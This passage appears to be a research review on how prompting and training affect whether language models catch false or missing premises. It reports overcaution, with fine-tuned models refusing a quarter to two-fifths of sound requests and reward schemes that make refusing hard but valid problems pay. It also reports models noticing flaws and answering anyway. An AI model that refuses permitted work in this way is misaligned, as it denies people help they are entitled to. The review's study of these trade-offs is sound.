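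Another approach is to supply the outside feedback. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers each verification question from retrieved documents. If its confidence in an answer is too low, it retrieves more documents and tries again, and it flags any claim it still can't verify. This helps when the model lacks a fact. It would do less for the funeral tribute, because no document about the Somme is likely to mention this grandfather. Unless one of the verification questions is about his age, the system would probably flag his service as unverified without detecting that it was impossible.

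A single follow-up question can also be enough feedback for a model to correct itself. In Jo's first car-wash study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its 20 wrong answers without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation). When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 95% of the trials. But Jo points out that the question is leading, since it reveals where the problem is.

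### One added instruction for impossible tasks

The 2026 evidence on prompting seems contradictory. On the SaliTrap benchmark of impossible tasks, Wu and colleagues put one of three short instructions before every task. The open check asked the model to consider whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements, and to stop if they did not. The fixed verdict required it to first write one sentence judging the task feasible or infeasible. The warning said that the task might contain an impossible premise.

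| Instruction | GLM-5.1: avoided the trap | GLM-5.1: never raised the problem | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: avoided the trap | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: never raised the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Open check | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Fixed verdict | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

All three instructions greatly helped both models, and the open check helped most. The fixed verdict nearly eliminated replies that never mentioned the problem, but it increased avoidance the least. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format leads models to write a perfunctory verdict that doesn't affect the rest of the reply. In terms of the five steps, the model would have made the comparison but not acted on it. They do not break down the remaining replies, which made up 56% of GLM-5.1's total with the fixed verdict.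 The model may have noticed the trap late in some of them, and in others it may have noticed early and done the calculation anyway.

### Similar prompts on matched pairs

Results on CORE-100, which has matched Active and Removed prompts, are much less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models and preregistered the comparisons, fixing their analysis before they collected the data. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. A fourth prompt, which was not preregistered, told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was missing. The table shows the change in selectivity.

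| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the twelve preregistered comparisons showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, gained 0.041. Six of the twelve changes were negative. The fourth prompt did the most damage, because DeepSeek R1 applied nonexistent constraints in an additional 31% of trials.

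Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised its rate of applying real constraints by 0.4 percentage points and its rate of applying nonexistent ones by 4.9 points. It had room to improve on real constraints, because it had often missed them when an object had to be at the destination. Perhaps it listed conditions such as the shop being open but not the car being there, but Li and colleagues don't report what the lists contained.

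The same prompt had much better results on HOB, an earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues. The share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout improved only on prompts without a hidden constraint, and its score on prompts with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, so extra caution can't explain its gain. The two benchmarks differ in their scenarios, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference matters.

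### Why the two benchmarks disagree

SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, so a prompt that makes a model object more often will raise the model's score even if it gets no better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

Suppose a tester has 100 requests to move sand in an open funnel and 100 matching requests to move it in a bucket. The tester runs a model on all 200 requests with no added instruction, then again with each of two different instructions.

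| Prompt | Objects to the funnel | Objects to the bucket | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Instruction A | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Instruction B | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.55 |

Both instructions double the number of traps the model catches, and they look equally good on the funnel tasks alone. But with instruction A, the model also makes 30 more mistaken objections, so its selectivity stays the same. SaliTrap can't show which of the two instructions its prompts resemble.

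False alarms may be only part of the explanation. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided few traps to begin with, while the four models in the CORE-100 experiment already respected most real constraints, so they had less room to improve. The tasks also differ in what counts as success. GLM-5.1 often noticed a trap early and did the calculation anyway, and two of the three SaliTrap instructions explicitly told it to stop. In CORE-100, a model only chooses between two options, so such an instruction is of little use. Adding bucket versions to SaliTrap would show how much of the improvement is real.

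### The same structure in a longer prompt

The car-wash studies show how much the rest of the prompt matters. In the first, from February 2026, Jo tested parts of a prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. One part was STAR, a framework from interview preparation that makes the model write the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another was a user profile, which included the user's car and the fact that it was parked in the driveway.

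| Added to the prompt | Trials in which the model said "drive" |
| --- | --- |
| Expert role only | 0% |
| Role and profile | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and profile | 95% |

Supplying the facts helped much less than making the model state the goal. Prompts that only recall facts may therefore not be enough, since the model usually answered "walk" even when given the facts. The task line seems to have made the difference. It was mainly about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct STAR replies and about the person in the three wrong ones.

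STAR also made mistakes harder to correct. The leading follow-up question corrected every wrong answer given under prompts with only a role or a profile, but only two of the three given under STAR. Three cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but a model that has just given a four-step argument for walking has more text to contradict.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then moved STAR into the system prompt of InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews. This prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, with rules about style, length and the exact use of numbers. With the original prompt of about ten lines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials in a repeat run. With the long prompt, it did so in none of 20 trials with one job candidate's profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

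Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four STAR headings, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. With the second profile, seven of 20 replies mentioned this requirement, but only two of those seven counted as recommending driving. Four other replies counted as recommending driving but did not mention the requirement.

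The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The long prompt also had the model play a job candidate and suggested 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four headings. Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time or change their order. Extended thinking was also off. With it on, the model could have checked the plan before responding and still led with its answer.

The perfect score with the short prompt also calls for caution, because Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR and the newer model might have answered correctly anyway. Both studies also used a single question whose right answer is "drive". Neither included a version about buying a gift card, which doesn't require the car, so they can't show whether STAR made the model better at telling when the car is needed or just more inclined to answer "drive".

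### Longer reasoning, and a problem with the grades

Another way to try to get a model to check is to give it more time to reason. In the routing study, which used scenarios from HOB, Li and colleagues set the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write before it answers, to 256, 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

With reasoning on, the four models got 78% to 89% of the Active prompts right, but at most 22% of the Removed ones, compared with 60% to 79% of the Removed ones in the main experiment. Changing the reasoning budget made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models apply constraints too readily and that more reasoning doesn't help.

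DeepSeek R1's results cast serious doubt on this. R1 always writes a reasoning trace, and its service has no setting for the trace's length, so the four budgets were the same test repeated. R1 should have scored about the same as in the main experiment, where it got 76% of the Removed prompts right, but it got 17% to 20%. Something other than the amount of reasoning must have changed, most likely the grading or the prompts. The impossible negative accuracy also comes from the budget test.

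For two other models, the budgets also differed less than they appear to. Claude's service has a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens, so its two lowest settings were identical. GPT-5.4 offered only low, medium and high effort.

The routing study's prompt results raise the same doubt. Its four prompts, which closely match those in the CORE-100 experiment, lowered accuracy on Removed prompts by 28 to 65 percentage points across ten models. The effects were nearly always far smaller on CORE-100, where a simple program read the answers.

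| Model and prompt | Extra errors on Removed prompts, routing study | Extra errors on Removed prompts, CORE-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, think step by step | 40.4 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.4, list conditions | 44.7 points | 4.9 points |
| DeepSeek R1, break down the goal | 56.5 points | −0.9 points |

The items and answer formats differ, but those differences probably don't explain gaps this large. The CORE-100 figures are the better guide, and they suggest that these prompts usually make little difference either way. CORE-100 did not vary the reasoning budget, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes models more selective.

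### Someone has to ask for the check

The grandson who pastes in the family story has no reason to run Chain-of-Verification on it. If he doubted the dates, he could look up the battle and do the subtraction himself. Jo's follow-up question has the same limitation, because only someone who already realized the car must be there would think to ask it.

A developer can get around this by adding a standing instruction to every conversation, but the model then applies it to sound requests too. Suppose 5 in every 100 requests contain a false premise, and the instruction raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 5. Per 100 requests, the model would catch 1.5 more false premises and wrongly object to 4.75 more sound requests. The instruction would also have to work alongside everything else in the prompt, which STAR failed to do in InterviewMate.

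The developer also has to guess what kind of mistake to expect. Wu and colleagues' best instruction covers tools, materials and conditions, which suits a benchmark that features many objects such as funnels and compasses. It does little to prompt a model writing a funeral tribute to compare the years 1931 and 1916.

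## Training a model to check without being told

Training could teach a model to check what a claim implies even when nothing in the prompt mentions checking. To be useful, this habit would also have to extend to kinds of claims that the training did not cover, and it should seldom lead the model to object to a sound claim.

### When a check pays

A check takes time and sometimes leads to a mistaken objection, so it isn't always worth making. On average, it pays when

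*p* × *d* × *h* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the check catches a false claim, and *h* is the harm avoided by catching it. On the right, *c* is the burden of the check, *f* is the chance of objecting to a sound claim, and *a* is the harm done by such an objection.

Suppose a false claim that the model misses wastes 100 minutes of a user's time, a check adds half a minute of waiting, and a mistaken objection wastes 10 minutes. Suppose also that, by checking, the model catches 60% of false claims and objects to 2% of sound ones.

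| | Everyday requests | Training problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a false claim | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected benefit of a check | 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3.00 | 0.001 × 0.6 × 100 = 0.06 |
| Expected cost of a check | 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.69 | 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.70 |
| Net gain in minutes | 2.31 | −0.64 |

The check works equally well in both columns, but it is worthwhile only when more than about 1.2% of claims are false. False claims are rarer than that in the second column, so a model trained on it learns to skip the check and then skips it with users too.

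The effect should be strongest in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. If every problem has an answer, *p* is zero and objecting can only lower the reward. Adding flawed problems helps only if the rewards change too, because *h* is zero when the answer key still expects a number for those problems.

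### What happens when every problem has an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 solvable competition problems. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%, and the other three models refused at most 1%. In one of these problems, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive integers on a blackboard, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the run's starting number from the problem statement. A trained model assumed that there were 18 integers, which nothing in the problem supports, and answered 37.

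*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that have false premises and some that omit an essential detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much medicine to give it. A model abstains if it declines to answer definitively, for example by pointing out the problem or asking for the missing detail. The paper tests 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

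Two of those models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were reasoning versions of ordinary models and abstained 24% less on average than the originals. Both learned by imitating reasoning traces from other models, so any effect of rewards on them was indirect. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose as the model learned to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, though it fell on questions with missing context. It then dropped in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

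When s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Kirichenko and colleagues also found more doubt in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models often noticed a missing premise early but hesitated to commit to that judgement, and wrote two to four times as much as they did on sound questions. These models completed most of an implication check but failed to act on it, as one would expect if training had never rewarded them for objecting.

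The pattern isn't universal, though. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems. One problem gives the share of a library's books in German as 10% and later as 20%, and the task is to work out how many are in Spanish. The researchers gave each flawed problem to 15 models, once on its own and once with an instruction to look for errors in the premises.

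| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, but R1, the reasoning model, reported half as many errors as V3. Switching reasoning on made all three sizes of Qwen3 report errors more often, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The difference may depend on what each developer rewarded, but none of these comparisons can isolate that. The second column also makes the models look a little better than it should, since Li and colleagues don't report how often the same instruction made models object to the sound originals.

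### Two names for one drug

The most direct remedy is to train the model on flawed requests paired with good replies. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tried this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Each request said that the brand-name drug had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take the generic instead. To catch the mistake, a model has to infer that the generic is the same drug and so would have the same side effects.

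The five models dated from 2023 and 2024, and earlier work by the same group had found that they matched brand and generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the note for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B did best, refusing 21 times. A brand-name tablet can differ from a generic in its inactive ingredients, so the requests aren't strictly impossible, but a note that doesn't mention that both contain the same drug would mislead people.

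Prompting helped the larger models a great deal. When told they could reject a request with a logical flaw, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 flawed requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When also told to recall both names first, each refused 47 and gave the right reason. With both hints, Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. For Llama 3 8B, prompting mostly increased refusals without the right reason, from 1 to 33.

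Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, to respond as if they had been given the hints. Each of the 300 training examples paired a request without hints with a reply that GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini had written when given both hints. The examples are less varied than their number suggests, because they cover only 50 drugs, with two requests per drug (brand to generic and generic to brand) and three replies to each request.

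On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, the results without any hints were:

| | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 12% | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| Refused for the right reason | 5% | 79% | 0% | 70% |

The models also refused requests about singers and performers, writers, and places more often. *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives examples of these requests. In one, the user says that George Orwell's works are forbidden and asks for a note telling people to read Eric Arthur Blair's instead (Orwell was Blair's pen name). In another, the user warns of a disaster in the Big Apple and asks for a note sending travellers to New York City.

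The training transfers to new facts, but whether it transfers to new kinds of claim is much less certain. All of these requests say that something is wrong with A and ask for a note recommending B, where A and B are the same thing. All 300 training examples had that form too, and the ideal reply was always a refusal. A model could therefore do well by refusing any request of that form, without checking whether A and B are the same. The refusals that lacked the right reason, 21 for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Llama 3 8B, look like the result of this shortcut.

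The test for over-refusal strengthens the suspicion. It contained 20 sound requests based on real drug recalls, cancelled events and government announcements. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12, which gives false-alarm rates of 25% and 40%. With only 20 cases, the true rates could plausibly be from 11% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini and from 22% to 61% for Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not lead to over-rejection, noting that the models explained their refusals and did about as well as before on ten general benchmarks. But a user with a genuine recall notice still doesn't get the note if the model explains its refusal, and general benchmarks contain few requests of this kind. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the refusal rate on cancer drugs gives a rough selectivity of 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.59 for Llama 3 8B.

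Including similar but sound requests in the training data might fix much of this. For example, a request for a note telling people to switch from Tylenol to ibuprofen has the same form as the flawed request, but a model should write it if the side effects are real. With both kinds in the data, only a model that compared the two drugs could get every example right.

### Rewards for asking

Reinforcement learning can mix flawed and sound problems in the same way. After measuring the damage from answer-only rewards, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions. A model scored 1 for solving a sound problem or for replying "I don't know" to a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Three of the four models refused between 79% and 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The fourth and smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 4% and learned little until unanswerable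 problems made up 30% of its training set. Replacing only 1% of the problems had little effect on any of the models. This fits the incentive calculation, in which rare flaws aren't worth looking for, though 1% may also have been too few examples to learn from.

The training lowered accuracy moderately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems, and the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a contest set of 40 problems. When half of the training problems were flawed, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

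The training also seemed to transfer from mathematics to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these, up from 9%. But all of the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that had started to answer "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Every question also included an instruction to say so when in doubt, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would do this without being told.

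The reward also encourages a model to treat difficulty as a sign of a flaw. A wrong answer to a sound problem earns 0, and so does an unnecessary refusal, so the model loses nothing by refusing a sound problem it would have got wrong. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is flawed and *s* the chance that the model would solve it if it were sound. Refusing earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*s*, so refusing is better when *q* > *s*/(1 + *s*). For an easy problem with *s* = 0.9, the model should refuse only if the chance of a flaw is above 47%. For a hard one with *s* = 0.2, the threshold is 17%.

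Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, penalized false alarms directly. They removed one quantity from each of a set of grade-school problems and had a second model play a user who could supply it. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.5 for asking a question when something was missing, and lost 0.5 for asking when nothing was missing. In one problem, Axel has 50 silver pesos, and Anna has twice as many silver pesos and 40 more gold pesos than he does. Before training, Qwen3-8B asked whether gold and silver pesos had the same value. After training, it asked for the missing quantity, the number of gold pesos Axel had.

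The table shows the best result for each model on the flawed problems, with reasoning on for the two Qwen models.

| Model | Flawed problems solved, before and after | Needless questions on sound problems, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15% → 73.98% | 0.00% → 5.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.92% → 85.53% | 0.08% → 5.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15% → 74.49% | 0.08% → 12.59% |

The gains from training are large, but when flaws are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the model's questions. The trained Qwen3-8B asked a question on 99% of the flawed problems. If one problem in 20 were flawed, it would ask about five useful questions and nearly five needless ones per 100 problems.

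Training also reversed the effect of reasoning on Qwen3-8B's score on the flawed problems. Switching reasoning on lowered the score from 55.6% to 44.9% before training, but raised it from 81.7% to 85.5% afterward. This is some of the better evidence that extra reasoning helps once a model has been trained to use it for checking.

Qwen3-8B improved from 17% to 60% on harder problems written by other researchers, but the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 52 problems. When Wang and colleagues added distracting details to their own problems, the trained model still asked a question in 95% of cases but reached the right answer in only 49%. The prompt always told the model to ask for any information it needed, so these results don't show that it would ask without being told, either.

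In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted the model to check problems for flaws without a separate screening prompt. They used about 120,000 flawed problems and graded five kinds of reply. An invented question, how far a train travels in three hours, shows how the replies differ.

| Reply | Example | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for what is missing | How fast is the train going? | +1.0 |
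| Gives a formula | 3*v* kilometres, where *v* is the speed in km/h | +0.6 |
| Declines | There isn't enough information | +0.3 |
| States an assumption | At 60 km/h, it goes 180 kilometres | −0.3 |
| Invents a value silently | 180 kilometres | −1.0 |

Replies to 274 held-out problems were scored using the same five categories. Answer-only training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7, while the new rewards raised it to 51.7. Rewarding only "I don't know" raised it to 48.7. Early in training, the model learned to decline, and it learned more gradually to ask or give a formula. Answer-only training usually lowered scores, but it slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's, from 3.3 to 6.2.

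The share of flawed problems mattered here too. In a shorter run, raising it from 10% to 50% increased the score on flawed problems from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on sound grade-school problems from 92.5% to 82.1%. Tong and colleagues settled on 30%. They report accuracy on sound problems but do not report false alarms separately, so their results do not distinguish a needless question from an arithmetic slip.

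All of this mostly concerns missing information rather than false information, and the two call for different checks. A model can spot a missing speed by trying to solve the problem and getting stuck. Nothing is missing from the grandfather's story, so a model can write the whole tribute without getting stuck. To catch the mistake, it has to bring in the date of the Somme, which the request doesn't ask for. A model could become very good at spotting missing information without getting any better at spotting false information.

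The closest test of rewards on false premises used images. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that make a false assumption about an image, along with matching questions that don't. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples, then rewarded it for the right answer, the right format, and reasoning that a second model judged to be coherent. The share of questions it judged correctly rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Of the premises it called false, 86.2% were false, up from 84.0%. The model caught more false premises without raising false alarms more often, but the gain is small, and the same automated process produced both the training and the test questions.

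Newer benchmarks may allow better tests. *RPCBench* (2026) contains recommendation requests whose premises are contradictory, misleading or unsupported, and pairs each request with a correct version.

### Critics that are too timid or too eager

Some researchers train models to criticize answers instead of premises, and these critics develop the same problems. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to comment on another model's solutions, which that model then revised. At first they based the critic's reward only on whether the revised answer was right. With one version of this reward, the critic became too cautious and left wrong answers alone. Another version gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, and the critic then objected too readily and led the other model to abandon correct answers.

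In both cases, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. Adding an earlier training stage solved this by rewarding the critic simply for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. The equivalent for premises would be to reward a model for telling false claims from sound ones before rewarding it for a helpful reply.

*ReCrit* (2026) uses a single reward to train a model to correct its own mistakes without abandoning right answers. The model gets a large reward for correcting a mistake and a smaller one for keeping a right answer. It gets a penalty for abandoning a right answer but only a weak one for staying wrong, because a strong penalty for staying wrong would teach it to change answers blindly. A reward for premise checking could work almost the same way, with a light penalty for missing a falsehood that the model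 lacked the knowledge to detect.

### Training on consequences

Another approach is to train a model to have consistent beliefs, so that it has fewer contradictions to catch. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) sets two goals. A model should be coherent, meaning that the statements it considers probable are compatible, and complete, meaning that if it considers a statement probable, it also considers the statement's implications probable. The second goal is a probabilistic version of logical omniscience, so no training can fully achieve it.

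The method has four steps:

1. Start with a seed statement, which may come from a trusted source, a user or the model itself.
2. Have the model write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate how likely each statement is to be true, and find the most probable combination that contains no contradictions.
4. Fine-tune the model on that combination.

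The paper's example starts from the false seed that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Suppose the model gives this a probability of 0.2. It then derives that the UK is famous for country music (0.15) and writes the contradicting statement that country music originated in the United States (0.95). Accepting the seed means also accepting that the UK is famous for country music and rejecting the American origin, for a combined score of 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0015. Rejecting the first two statements and accepting the third scores 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.646, so the model trains on the American origin.

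Unlike ordinary training on a document, this method checks a claim's implications before the model learns anything. But if the seed is false and comes from a source the method treats as trusted, the method selects the first combination by default, and training teaches the model both the falsehood and what it implies. The method also can't correct a model that is confidently wrong about the related facts.

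By the three standards, the method's main weakness is unprompted use. The training program requests the derivations, and the model learns the results. The model may then know in more contexts that country music is American, but the procedure doesn't teach it to derive consequences from a new claim in a conversation. The grandfather's story would still be new to the model, because training on other people's birth years would not have included his.

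Consistency training can also work on behaviour. A model answers a plain prompt and is then trained to respond the same way when the prompt contains a distraction or a misleading hint. For an implication check, the plain prompt could be the conflict question about a man born in 1931, and the distracting one could be the request for a tribute. The drug-name study did something similar when it used replies written with hints to train models on prompts without hints, and GPT-4o-mini supplied a third of its own training replies. The approach suits unused knowledge because the model can already produce the right response. The training still needs sound requests alongside the false ones, because otherwise the easiest thing for the model to learn is to object to every request.

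### Testing a passage before learning from it

*Negation Neglect* showed that models can absorb a false claim even from documents that say it is false. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) tries to prevent this by having the model examine a passage before training on it.

The system first measures how surprising the passage is, using the same loss as ordinary training. If the passage is surprising enough, the model writes a series of questions and answers about it. Some cover background facts, some ask whether each cause could really have the stated effect, and some ask what else would be true if the passage were right. The model then checks its answers one by one. A failure on a question about a cause or a consequence ends the series. The system then trains the model on the questions and answers that passed, giving slightly more weight to those from passages whose series lasted longer.

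Autolearn is the only method in this section that automates the first of the five steps, noticing that a check is needed. This step worked well in a test of Qwen3-14B on 60 science passages. All 20 passages about familiar facts were below the threshold, while the 20 about recent discoveries and the 20 containing plausible falsehoods were all above it.

The check hardly separated true passages from false ones. Of the true new passages, 14 of 20 (70%) survived every question, as did 13 of the 19 false ones that Choi could test (68%). Every false passage contributed something to the training. Giving more weight to passages that survived longer made no measurable difference. Choi attributes much of the problem to the model giving plausible answers from general knowledge without really testing what the passage says.

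The instructions for the check suggest a further reason. When the model writes questions about consequences, it is told to look for conflicts with known facts. But when it grades the answers, it is told to judge only whether each one follows from the premise, even if the premise is false. Suppose a passage says that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres, and the model answers that he must have earlier race results. That answer passes because it follows from the premise, and no step checks whether those results exist. A change to the grading prompt would be easy to test.

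The false passages did little harm. On direct questions about them, the model's accuracy was about 42% before training and between 42% and 53% afterwards, depending on the settings. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 19 questions, in which case the model answered at most two more questions correctly after training.

Surprise would probably be a weaker trigger for checking in conversation than in training. It measures how hard text is for the model to predict, and a false story can be easy to predict. For example, a grandfather born in 1931 could not have fought at the Somme in 1916, but families often write about grandfathers at the Somme, and 1931 is an ordinary birth year.
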